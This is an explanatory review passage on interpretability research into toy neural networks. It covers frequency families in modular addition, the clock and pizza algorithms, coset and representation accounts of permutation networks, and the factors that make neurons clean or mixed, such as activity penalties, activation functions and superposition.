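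Multiples of a frequency wrap around modulo p. With p = 23 and a main frequency of 5, the third multiple is 15, which gives the same cosine as 8. A researcher who finds a second frequency should check whether it is a multiple of the first modulo p before calling the neuron mixed. In Yip and colleagues' transformers, the second-strongest frequency was usually twice the strongest. That matches the leakage calculated here for output weights but not for input weights, though the calculation omits attention and learned number vectors.

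### A neuron that never settles

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training does not always drive a neuron to one frequency. The network is a single ReLU neuron with input weights u for the first number, v for the second, and output weights w. It trains without weight decay on the whole table of addition modulo p, where p is a prime of at least 5. One neuron cannot learn addition, but its weights might still settle on one frequency. An open problem written by the language model Claude Fable 5, under the direction of Lionel Levine, was whether this happens with probability 1, provided that the neuron starts out active for at least one pair of numbers.

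In Memana's first construction, the neuron dies. Its starting weights make it active for only one pair, (0, 0), with an activation of ε. The correct answer is 0, but the output weight for 0 is −A while the others are zero, so the neuron lowers the score of the right answer. Gradient descent corrects this by raising that output weight and reducing the activation at the same time. If A is large enough compared with ε, the activation reaches zero before the output weight catches up with the others. For example, with p = 7 and A = ε = 1, the gap between them has only fallen from 1 to 0.65 by then. The neuron is now inactive for every pair, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change again.

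The frozen weights have one value at 0 and another everywhere else. A single spike like this contains all frequencies equally, as do the weights of the rote network. There are (p − 1)/2 frequencies, so each has a share of 2/(p − 1), which is a third for p = 7 and 1.8% for p = 113. If the starting weights are slightly different, the final shares are not exactly equal, but the neuron still dies with several frequencies. These starting points fill a small region, so random starting weights have a nonzero probability of falling there.

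In the other construction, the neuron stays active and memorises one entry of the table. It again starts out active only for (0, 0), but now its output weights favour the correct answer. Training keeps increasing u(0), v(0) and the output weight for 0. As u(0) grows, the pre-activations for pairs such as (0, 3) rise towards zero. If the neuron became active for (0, 3), it would raise the score of 0 when the answer is 3. The gradient therefore pushes v(3) down just enough to keep the pre-activation at zero, and the neuron never becomes active for a second pair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted this part, and Memana reviewed and edited it.

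The loss on (0, 0) goes to zero, while the loss on every other pair stays at log p, the loss of a uniform guess. From every starting point in the region, the weights approach a spike and each frequency's share tends to 2/(p − 1).

Small starting weights don't prevent the neuron from dying, because only the ratio of A to ε matters. The neuron can die because half of ReLU is flat, so most of the table can have no effect on the neuron's training. The appendix extends the result to smooth activation functions with a flat half and to full-batch gradient descent with a fixed step size. It does not cover Adam, momentum, training on small batches, or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose slope is positive everywhere.

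The proof also has little bearing on wide networks. Both constructions require a neuron that starts out active for exactly one of the p² pairs, which is rare. If that pair is (0, 0), every other number a must satisfy u(a) < −v(0) and v(a) < −u(0). If the starting weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, each a meets both conditions with probability at most ¼. The probability that a neuron starts this way is therefore below ½p² · 4^−(p−1), which is about 5% at p = 5 but less than one in ten billion at p = 23. Neurons might reach the same end from other starting points, but the proof does not establish how often.

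You can check for dead neurons and neurons that have memorised one entry by counting the input pairs that activate each neuron. A dead neuron has none, and a neuron that has memorised one entry has exactly one. Dead neurons add nothing to any score, so they should not count as evidence against clean families.

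## Recognise where clean families break down in small tasks

Some neurons involved in modular addition don't fit a single frequency. The frequencies they mix and the layer they are in often indicate why.

### A second frequency, or half of one

In narrow layers, some neurons have a visible second frequency. To measure how this depends on width, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks with p = 59 for each combination of three designs and four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. They left out dead neurons and fitted the pre-activations of the others with one wave, then with two waves of different frequencies. In wider layers, second frequencies were rarer and a single wave fitted better. Training a wider copy of a network is therefore a simple way to test whether its neurons mix frequencies because the layer is too narrow.

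If a neuron's second frequency is a multiple of its main one modulo p, ReLU leakage can explain it. If it is the main frequency of another family, the two families may have interfered through the learned number vectors they share. McCracken and colleagues suggest that one family can slightly alter these vectors and so add its own frequency to another family's neurons.

When a network is far wider than the task needs, a few of its neurons follow a wave with half the frequency of an ordinary neuron's wave. Half of an odd frequency is not a whole number, so the wave doesn't join up with itself after one trip around the clock. For example, half of frequency 21 gives a wave with 10½ turns, and a Fourier transform puts about 40% of its power at frequency 10 and about 40% at 11. Such a neuron fails any reasonable threshold for having a single frequency.

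The appendix calls these "fine-tuning neurons" and reports them in about 25% of runs. In one network trained modulo 91, a group of them had frequencies 42, 35, 28, 21, 14 and 7, from strongest to weakest. These are the odd multiples of 42 modulo 91, in order. For example, 3 × 42 = 126, which is 35 modulo 91, and 5 × 42 = 210, which is 28. ReLU causes leakage into odd multiples in the input weights, so this group may be an extreme case of leakage. The network had two such groups of four neurons each, and deleting a whole group barely changed the network's accuracy.

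### How many families to expect

Networks with learned number vectors or more than one hidden layer use only a few of the roughly p/2 frequencies, so a missing frequency is not necessarily a fault. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies used for moduli up to 4,999, both prime and composite, and a logarithmic curve fitted the counts closely.

They also calculated how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies, chosen at random and equally strong, so that the score of candidate c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over those frequencies. The correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every wrong answer by more than δm if

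m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 50% chance of a lead of about 0.16m, this simplifies to m > ln p. The number of frequencies, m, must therefore exceed 4.1 of the 29 available for p = 59, and 8.5 of the 2,499 available for p = 4,999. These thresholds are rough because the derivation approximates each cosine by a parabola, but they show why a few frequencies can suffice.

With p = 66, the families at frequencies 22 and 33 had far fewer neurons than the others. Both frequencies divide 66 exactly. A wave of frequency 33, for example, has one value at all even numbers and another at all odd numbers, so a small family at these frequencies doesn't indicate a problem.

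### Later layers mix three kinds of wave

In the first layer, a typical pre-activation is the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*. The activation function creates products of these waves, so a later neuron can also receive a wave in *a* + *b*.

McCracken and colleagues ran their replacement test across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and counted a setting as a success only if all ten networks trained with it kept 100% accuracy. Waves in a and waves in b were enough at every depth in fully connected networks, but only for the first layer in transformers. Neurons in later layers could carry waves in a and b, a wave in a + b, or a combination, and for most settings the networks kept their accuracy only when the fit allowed all of these. The proportions of these types depended on training, and at a few settings nearly all second-layer neurons were best fitted without a wave in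 a + b.

You can see the mixture by recording a neuron's pre-activation for every input pair in a p × p table and applying a Fourier transform in both directions. For frequency k, a wave in a appears at position (k, 0), a wave in b at (0, k) and a wave in a + b at (k, k). A neuron with all three still has only one frequency, so it passes the sorting test, but its family label is no longer enough to determine what it computes.

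### The clock and the pizza

Even clean first-layer families do not always determine which algorithm a network runs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers trained with p = 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight on every input. Both solved the task and placed the numbers on circles, with number x at angle ωx, where ω = 2πk/p, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they ran different algorithms.

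The transformer with ordinary attention used the procedure Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b to get the point at angle ω(a + b). For example, the horizontal coordinate of that point is cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb. Candidate c then gets the score cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The transformer with constant attention used what they call the pizza algorithm:

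1. Take the average of the points for a and b. It lies inside the circle, at angle ω(a + b)/2 or directly opposite, and its distance from the centre is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|.
2. Use absolute values to double the angle, so that opposite points count as the same. This works because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t.
3. Give candidate c the score |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the points nearest that line form two opposite slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name. ReLU can easily compute absolute values, while the clock algorithm needs multiplication, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to attention.

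The two algorithms differ in how the correct answer's score depends on the distance between a and b. With p = 7 and k = 1, the scores are:

| Hours between a and b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

A pizza therefore works poorly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Other frequencies can compensate, and so can a companion circle at twice the frequency. The companion adds −cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), the same term that Yip and colleagues found in their constant-attention networks. By the end of training, the companions mattered little, since the three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy and the three companions alone gave 16.7%.

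Zhong and colleagues used three tests to distinguish the algorithms:

- **Distance irrelevance.** Take the correct answer's score for every input pair. Compute the standard deviation among pairs with the same a − b, average over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mostly on a − b. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85.
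- **Gradient symmetricity.** Compare how a candidate's score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. In a pizza, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so the responses are equal. Their cosine similarity averaged 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.
- **Circle isolation.** Keep only one circle of the number vectors and compare the resulting scores with each formula. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. With three circles kept, this network's accuracy was 91.4%, while the clock network still reached 100%.

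They then trained transformers with attention partway between constant and ordinary. At a fixed width, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch, and after several tries the team found the pizza algorithm in a transformer of width 1,024 with fully ordinary attention. So the design makes one algorithm more likely but doesn't determine which one a network learns. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock algorithm for some circles and the pizza algorithm for others.

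These comparisons cover only networks whose number vectors form clean circles. The team kept a network only if each of the four main principal components of these vectors was close to a single wave. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others showed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues found that plotting components with different frequencies against each other produces such curves, while plotting components with the same frequency produces a circle. This explains some of the strange plots, but not why a component would fail the single-wave test. A component may fail because two circles are equally strong, which lets principal components mix them arbitrarily even if every neuron is clean.

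### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Modulo 91, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by in this way, but a family can still narrow down the answer. With p = 59, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 away from it, because a shift of 4 moves its wave by 60/59 of a turn, almost exactly one full turn. Each family therefore gives more weight to a set of similar candidates, and the sets from several families overlap most strongly at the correct answer.

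The description fits both algorithms, so it is too broad to distinguish them. According to the paper's appendix, every neuron that follows a wave satisfies the paper's central theorem. The replacement tests are good evidence for waves, and hence for this description, but they don't show how a network turns the waves in a and b into a wave in a + b.

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a December 2025 paper by an overlapping team, makes a more specific argument. Suppose every pre-activation in a first-layer family has the form cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ′). The phases then determine the shape that the family's pre-activations trace out over all input pairs:

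- If φ = φ′ in every neuron, two quantities determine all the pre-activations: cos ωa + cos ωb and sin ωa + sin ωb. The points fill a disc, as the averages in the pizza algorithm do.
- If the two phases vary independently, four quantities are needed: the cosine and sine of ωa and of ωb. The points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

The clock requires a circle of points at angle ω(a + b). In the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their clock, the team instead found a disc, with two principal components explaining over 99% of the variance in a family's pre-activations. The team then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. With constant and with ordinary attention, this was usually a pair with a close to b, as expected if the phases match. A network that joins the two number vectors end to end, instead of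 adding them, formed a torus rather than a circle.

The paper concludes that the two kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm, but results in its appendices complicate this conclusion. In transformers with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons also contain a wave in a + b, which the assumed form leaves out. Gradient symmetricity still separates the two groups of networks. The groups are 0.77 apart in gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance, on a measure that is zero when two distributions match. Neither test classifies every network correctly.

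Most plausibly, both designs rely mainly on pizza-like families in the first layer, and ordinary attention adds some multiplication. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the definition of an algorithm is. Two networks can have the same families of single-frequency neurons and still differ in which inputs they handle less well. This difference is visible in a plot of the correct answer's score against a − b, but not from sorting the neurons.

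### Families of neurons that combine permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way to rearrange objects. Five cards in a row, for example, have 120 permutations. The network receives two permutations and must output the one that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second. Permutations form a group, which is a set of operations where any two combine into another operation in the set and each can be undone. Addition modulo p also forms a group, but the order of the inputs doesn't matter in addition, as it can with permutations.

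Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, replaced frequencies with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For the clock, hour x can be represented by a rotation by angle ωx, and each frequency gives a different representation. For permutations, one representation is the sign, which is +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. It comes from the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates, after leaving out the direction in which all five are equal.

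Their proposed algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and multiplies the result by ρ(c⁻¹), the inverse of the matrix for candidate answer c. The score for c is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest when c is correct. For the clock, this sum is 2 cos(ω(a + b − c)), so the algorithm generalises the one that Nanda and colleagues found.

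The 128 hidden neurons in one network sorted cleanly by representation. Seven belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard representation, and 2 were always off. The entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) explained 99.9% of the variance in the sign neurons and 88% in the standard ones. Deleting the standard representation's ρ(ab) part from the activations raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while deleting the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts had no effect. Replacing the neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) lowered the loss by 70%.

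### The same neurons sorted by coset

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design but reached a different conclusion. Their account depends on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the card in position 5 where it is. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the 24 permutations that move the card from position 5 to position 1. Grouping all 120 permutations by where they send that card gives five cosets. On a 66-hour clock, the even hours are a subgroup and the odd hours are its other coset.

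Stander and colleagues noticed that a neuron's input from each permutation took only a few distinct values, one per coset. In their example, a neuron tests whether the card in position 5 ends up in position 1. The first permutation moves this card to position i, and the second moves the card in position j to position 1, so the card from position 5 reaches position 1 only if i = j. The first permutation contributes 2i − 6 to the pre-activation and the second contributes 6 − 2j. The total is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when the card reaches position 1.

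ReLU removes negative values, so this neuron outputs zero both when i = j and when i is less than j. A second neuron with the opposite signs is positive when i is less than j, so the two outputs sum to zero only when i = j, which means the card has arrived. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of starting and final position, and their results identify the permutation.

Stander and colleagues sorted neurons this way by taking each neuron's input from one permutation, adding up its variance within each coset of a subgroup, and dividing by its total variance. A value near zero means that the input depends only on the coset. They searched all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects and all 1,455 for six. The search must exclude the subgroup containing only the permutation that moves nothing, because its cosets have one member each and always give zero. Across 228 networks,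 over 99% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these scored below one in a million. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects.

### What decided between the readings

Much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. If an input depends only on where one card goes, it lies within the standard representation once its average is removed. Neurons that detect where individual cards go would therefore fall into the standard family. Their combined outputs also give the 5 × 5 matrix of the final permutation, and weighted sums of its entries give ρ(ab). So finding ρ(ab) in the activations doesn't show that the network multiplied two matrices to get it.

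Other findings favour cosets:

- The matrix account doesn't predict that inputs would be constant on cosets. Apart from the sign, Stander and colleagues also found no evidence that the network stores matrices or multiplies them.
- Neurons that track the same coset have similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81%. Neurons whose subgroups are equivalent but fix different positions have a correlation of about zero, although they often belong to the same representation. A family sorted by representation can thus contain several smaller families with different jobs.
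- Neurons for one subgroup fell under either of two representations, depending on the run. Sorting by representation would treat them as different circuits, although they behave identically.

The team also changed the networks to test the cancellation between the two inputs. Reversing the sign of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as expected if each neuron and its partner together test for zero. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because modular addition networks also work with absolute values, and their families do follow representations.

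The coset account describes individual neurons better, but researchers kept looking for a complete explanation. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports further structure, called a ρ-set circuit, that helps connect the two accounts. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that a representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. In the standard representation, for example, five vectors can stand for the five cards. The matrices come from the representation, and the permutations that send one given vector to another form a coset.

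Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test than sorting or ablation. They turned their explanation into a proof that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a trained network, and this proof worked for a large fraction of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The representation families and the coset families had both passed ablation tests, but neither account was complete enough for such a proof.

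## What pushes features onto separate neurons or mixes them

In modular addition, frequencies compete within each neuron during training until one dominates. Other tasks don't have these frequencies, so something else must determine whether a neuron ends up with one feature or several. Experiments on small networks point to a penalty on activity, the shape of the activation function, and the number of features relative to the number of neurons.

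### The cost of staying above zero

A biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) built both facts into training by requiring activations to be non-negative and penalising the average squared activation. A neuron that follows a feature both above and below its average needs an added constant, a bias, to stay above zero, and this bias increases the penalty.

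The bias determines whether mixing is worthwhile. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two uncorrelated features, each measured relative to its average. A neuron that mixes them has activation z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. Two separate neurons have activations z′ = w₁s₁ + b′ and z″ = w₂s₂ + b″.

1. The average squared activation is the variance plus the square of the average. Both features average zero, so each neuron's average activation is its bias.
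2. Since the features are uncorrelated, the mixed neuron's variance equals the sum of the two separate variances, and the variances drop out of the comparison.
3. The mixed neuron therefore costs less if b² < b′² + b″².
4. Each bias only has to lift the neuron's lowest value to zero, so b = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), b′ = −min(w₁s₁) and b″ = −min(w₂s₂).

If some input minimizes both terms, b equals b′ + b″, and b² exceeds b′² + b″² by 2b′b″, so separate neurons are more efficient. If no input minimizes both, b can be smaller, and mixing may be more efficient.

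One mixed neuron can't preserve both features, so a fair example needs two neurons in each layout. The separate layout uses s₁ and s₂, each with its own bias. The mixed layout uses (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, which is the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, so the total variance stays the same. Both features range from −1 to 1 in three data sets:

- **Even corners.** The inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often.
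- **Correlated corners.** The same four inputs occur, but 90% of the time the two features are equal, which gives a correlation of 0.8.
- **Diamond.** The inputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often. The features are uncorrelated but never extreme together.

| Data set | Total variance | Squared biases, separate | Squared biases, mixed | Total cost, separate | Total cost, mixed |
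|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even corners | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlated corners | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Diamond | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation doesn't affect this comparison, because a combination of extremes requires the same bias whether it is rare or common, as long as it occurs at all.

### Range matters more than independence

Whittington and colleagues proved their result for statistically independent features, which can take their extreme values in every combination. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for any data set. Their theorem covers linear networks that recover every feature perfectly, with non-negative activations, more neurons than features, and penalties on squared activations and weights. For two features, every neuron in the cheapest network has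 at most one feature if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂c > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for all nonzero w₁ and w₂. Here c is the average of s₁s₂, and each feature's sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The strength of the weight penalty doesn't affect the condition.

With correlated corners, the left side exceeds the right by 2|w₁w₂| + 1.6w₁w₂. This is positive for all nonzero weights, so no mixed layout, including those not in the table, can do better. With the diamond and w₁ = w₂ = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the optimal network has mixed neurons.

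The condition can also be stated geometrically. For two uncorrelated features that range from −1 to 1, separate neurons are optimal if a circle of radius 1 fits inside the tightest outline without dents around the data. If the inputs fill a square evenly and we trim its four corners equally, separate neurons stay optimal until the square becomes a regular octagon, when 17% of the inputs are gone. Removing any number of inputs evenly from the middle leaves the outline unchanged, so separate neurons stay optimal.

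Dorrell and colleagues confirmed this sensitivity with a data set in which removing a single point changed the lowest-penalty linear network from one with separate features to one with mixed features. They then trained nonlinear networks on images with one lit pixel to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region, both as numbers from 1 to 9. With ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden neurons separated the two numbers when these were independent. Removing more corner combinations from the data made the neurons mix the numbers more, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlations that kept all combinations caused some mixing, but less than corner cuts with the same statistical dependence.

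Whittington and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of how rodents represent space. The model had to predict its location, nearby objects and the best action. Separate groups of neurons tracked location and objects when objects appeared in different places in different environments, but when objects stayed in the same places, the location neurons shifted their responses towards the objects.

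### ReLU neurons can avoid the bias

The argument about biases assumes that each activation is a linear function of the features over their whole range. A ReLU neuron can instead stay at zero for half the range while a second neuron is active over that half. Whittington and colleagues originally omitted this assumption from their second theorem, and a corrected version of the paper gives a counterexample.

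If two independent features, s₁ and s₂, are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, four neurons can encode them by computing ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), where u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Subtracting the second output from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, so both features can be recovered. The neurons need no biases. Every neuron mixes both features, but the total mean squared activity is ⅔, compared with 4/3 for the best linear layout with the same sum of squared output weights.

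The correction also proves that no non-negative layout with output weights of that size can have an activity cost below ⅔. But replacing u and v with s₁ and s₂ gives an activity cost of ⅔ as well, so in this example the activity cost doesn't favor either layout in a ReLU network.

For ReLU networks, the evidence for separation is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on mixtures of six independent features, with penalties on activity and weights. Every layer separated the features when the inputs were linear mixtures, but only the later layers did when the researchers cubed the inputs. They conjecture that the constraints separate features in any layer that can represent them linearly, which early layers can't do with cubed inputs.

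Whittington and colleagues found that leaving out any one of the constraints in their one-layer linear networks produced mixed neurons, and that encouraging sparse activity did not make up for missing constraints. Needing all the constraints limits what the result implies for ordinary training, which often includes ReLU and weight decay but, as they note, less commonly a penalty on activity.

### Tanh neurons follow the output classes

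The activation function also affects which features a neuron learns, because its slope determines how strongly each input changes the neuron's weights. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes, with two clusters in each. They fixed the output weights at 1 or −1 to simplify the analysis, and this did not change the main results.

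At each training step, a neuron's input weights w change in proportion to

Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is an input from cluster i, f′ is the slope of the activation function, and εᵢ is the output error on that input times the neuron's output weight. Suppose a neuron that supports the first class has a pre-activation of 2 for cluster 1 and −0.2 for cluster 2. If the errors are equal, the slopes alone decide how strongly each cluster pulls on it:

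| Activation function | Slope for cluster 1 | Slope for cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The ReLU neuron moves only towards cluster 1, so training strengthens a preference it had by chance. The tanh neuron is already near its maximum for cluster 1 and moves mostly towards cluster 2, so its responses within the class become more even.

In the experiments, all tanh neurons came to follow the direction that separates the two classes. Some ReLU neurons did the same, while others distinguished between clusters of the same class. As training went on, other groupings of the clusters became easier to recover from the ReLU networks and harder to recover from the tanh networks.

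The difference between tanh and ReLU networks depends on the task and on training noise. When each class occupied opposite corners of a square, so that no straight line could separate the classes, neither kind of neuron followed the classes. More noise during training made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

Every tanh neuron in this task is clean in the sense that it responds to one feature, but they all respond to the same one, the class. A ReLU neuron that fires only for cluster 1 is just as easy to interpret if a cluster counts as a feature. The task also has only one output. For tasks with several outputs, Alleman and colleagues measure disentanglement with scores that compare directions in the whole layer. Rotating the layer would not change these scores, so a high score doesn't mean that each output has its own neurons.

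### Mixed neurons in ReLU networks

*Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fanthomme and Monasson, 2020) gives more direct evidence about the neuron axes. Fanthomme and Monasson trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activations back into themselves at every time step. Each network had 1,000 neurons and two outputs, one for the running total of each of two noisy signals. Older inputs gradually faded from the totals.

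In the ReLU networks, each neuron's activation was ReLU(c₁y₁ + c₂y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the two totals. If (c₁, c₂) is plotted as an arrow, a neuron whose arrow is at 0 degrees depends only on the first total, one at 90 degrees only on the second, and one at 45 degrees on both equally. The ReLU neurons' arrows were spread evenly across all directions. With a sigmoidal activation function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the arrows clustered clearly around multiples of 90 degrees.

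Fanthomme and Monasson don't explain the peaks but suggest the learning process may be responsible. The even spread in ReLU networks fits the counterexample to the activity theorem, where rotating the pairs of neurons changes neither the activity penalty nor the information. These networks had no activity penalty anyway.

The wiring also affected the mixing. The input and output weights had been random and fixed, so every signal reached every neuron. When each signal instead had its own half of the neurons for both input and output, a ReLU network split into two independent populations with one total each. Restricting only the inputs or only the outputs brought the mixing back. When the halves overlapped slightly, only the neurons in the overlap were mixed. None of these changes noticeably affected accuracy, so a network can do a task equally well with clean or mixed neurons.

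In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) found mixing in a task that seems suited to specialized neurons. The network received an object and one of three contexts and had to list the object's properties, some of which applied in every context and others in only one. The hidden ReLU neurons formed four groups. One group was active in all three contexts and the other three were each active in two, so no neuron was specific to a single context.

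Such a network can still produce an output for context 1 alone. In the simplest case, it subtracts the group active in contexts 2 and 3 from the group that is always active. The trained network spread this work over all four groups, and each group corrected errors made by the others. These neurons sort into families, but a researcher who looked for one family per context would not find them.

Jarvis and colleagues attribute the pattern to learning speed. A group of neurons learns faster if its inputs correlate more strongly with the required outputs over all the examples where it is active. A group active in two contexts gets more useful examples than a group active in one, so the shared groups reduce the error first and leave little for specialists to learn. The same pattern held for four and five contexts, where each contextual group was active in all contexts but one. It also held with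 a second hidden layer.

They also prove that only this arrangement matches the ReLU network's course of learning, up to changes such as reordering the neurons. The proof narrows the possibilities to two, which they then compare by simulation. It assumes that the weights line up with the main directions of correlation in the data, and the networks had no penalty that would favour specialised neurons.

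ReLU gives a layer privileged axes, but it does not produce clean neurons on its own. Researchers have designed other activation functions to make neurons cleaner.

### More features than neurons

If a layer has fewer neurons than the task has features, it must drop some features or represent several features with the same neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a small model that compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx and reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error for each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

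With five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions, the result depended on how often features were absent:

- When features were usually present, the two most important ones each got a dimension of their own, and the model dropped the other three.
- When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the four most important ones formed two pairs. The features in a pair pointed in opposite directions along the same line.
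- At 90%, all five features were stored, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

We can calculate the trade-off for two features and a single hidden dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and when present, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has importance I.

- **Dedicated.** With W = (1, 0), the hidden value is x₁. The model recovers feature 1 perfectly and can only guess the average of feature 2. The loss is I(p/3 − p²/4).
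- **Shared.** With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the hidden value is x₁ − x₂. A positive value means feature 1 and a negative value means feature 2, so the model makes no error if only one is present. If both are present, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.4, the hidden value is 0.5. The model then outputs 0.5 and 0, and each is off by 0.4. The loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

Dropping feature 2 causes an error whenever it is present, which happens with probability p, while sharing causes an error only when both features are present, which happens with probability p². Sharing is therefore better if features are rare enough.

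| Probability p | Equal importance: dedicated | Equal importance: shared | I = 0.1: dedicated | I = 0.1: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.011 | 0.117 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 |

Sharing is better when p < 4I/(2 + 5I), a threshold of 57% for equal importance and 16% when I = 0.1. Fine-tuning the weights and biases would move these thresholds somewhat. Where the dedicated layout is better, the hidden unit is perfectly clean, but only because the model doesn't represent feature 2. A layer with clean neurons can therefore still leave out features relevant to its task.

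Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were present at a time. At small widths, the model stored only some of the features, although all were equally common. As the width grew, it stored more of them until every feature had a direction. At every width, the model stored more features than it had dimensions, so features had to share dimensions.

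They estimate that the width needed to store all n features grows in proportion to E ln(n/E), where E is the average number of features present at once. Here the needed width is about 265 times a constant of moderate size. Above that, doubling the width roughly halves the loss, so a wider layer can reduce interference even when it has far fewer neurons than features. When some features are more common than others, the model tends to store the common ones first.

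The hidden layer in these models has no activation function, so its coordinates are not neurons. The results predict when features must share dimensions, but not which neurons will be mixed. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, though, the features can't each have their own neuron.

### Mixing by chance

Features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can put two unrelated features on the same neuron and that training can keep them there.

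Their model is similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features and a penalty on the sum of absolute activations. The penalty pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one with the strongest starting weight for that feature. With m neurons, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m.

If two features share a neuron and their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one of them moves off the neuron. If the signs differ, the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other, and the ReLU at the output can separate them. With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair collides with probability 1/m. Half of the collisions have opposite signs, so about n²/(4m) mixed neurons should remain.

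For 256 features, this predicts 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Networks trained at widths in this range closely matched the prediction. Reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

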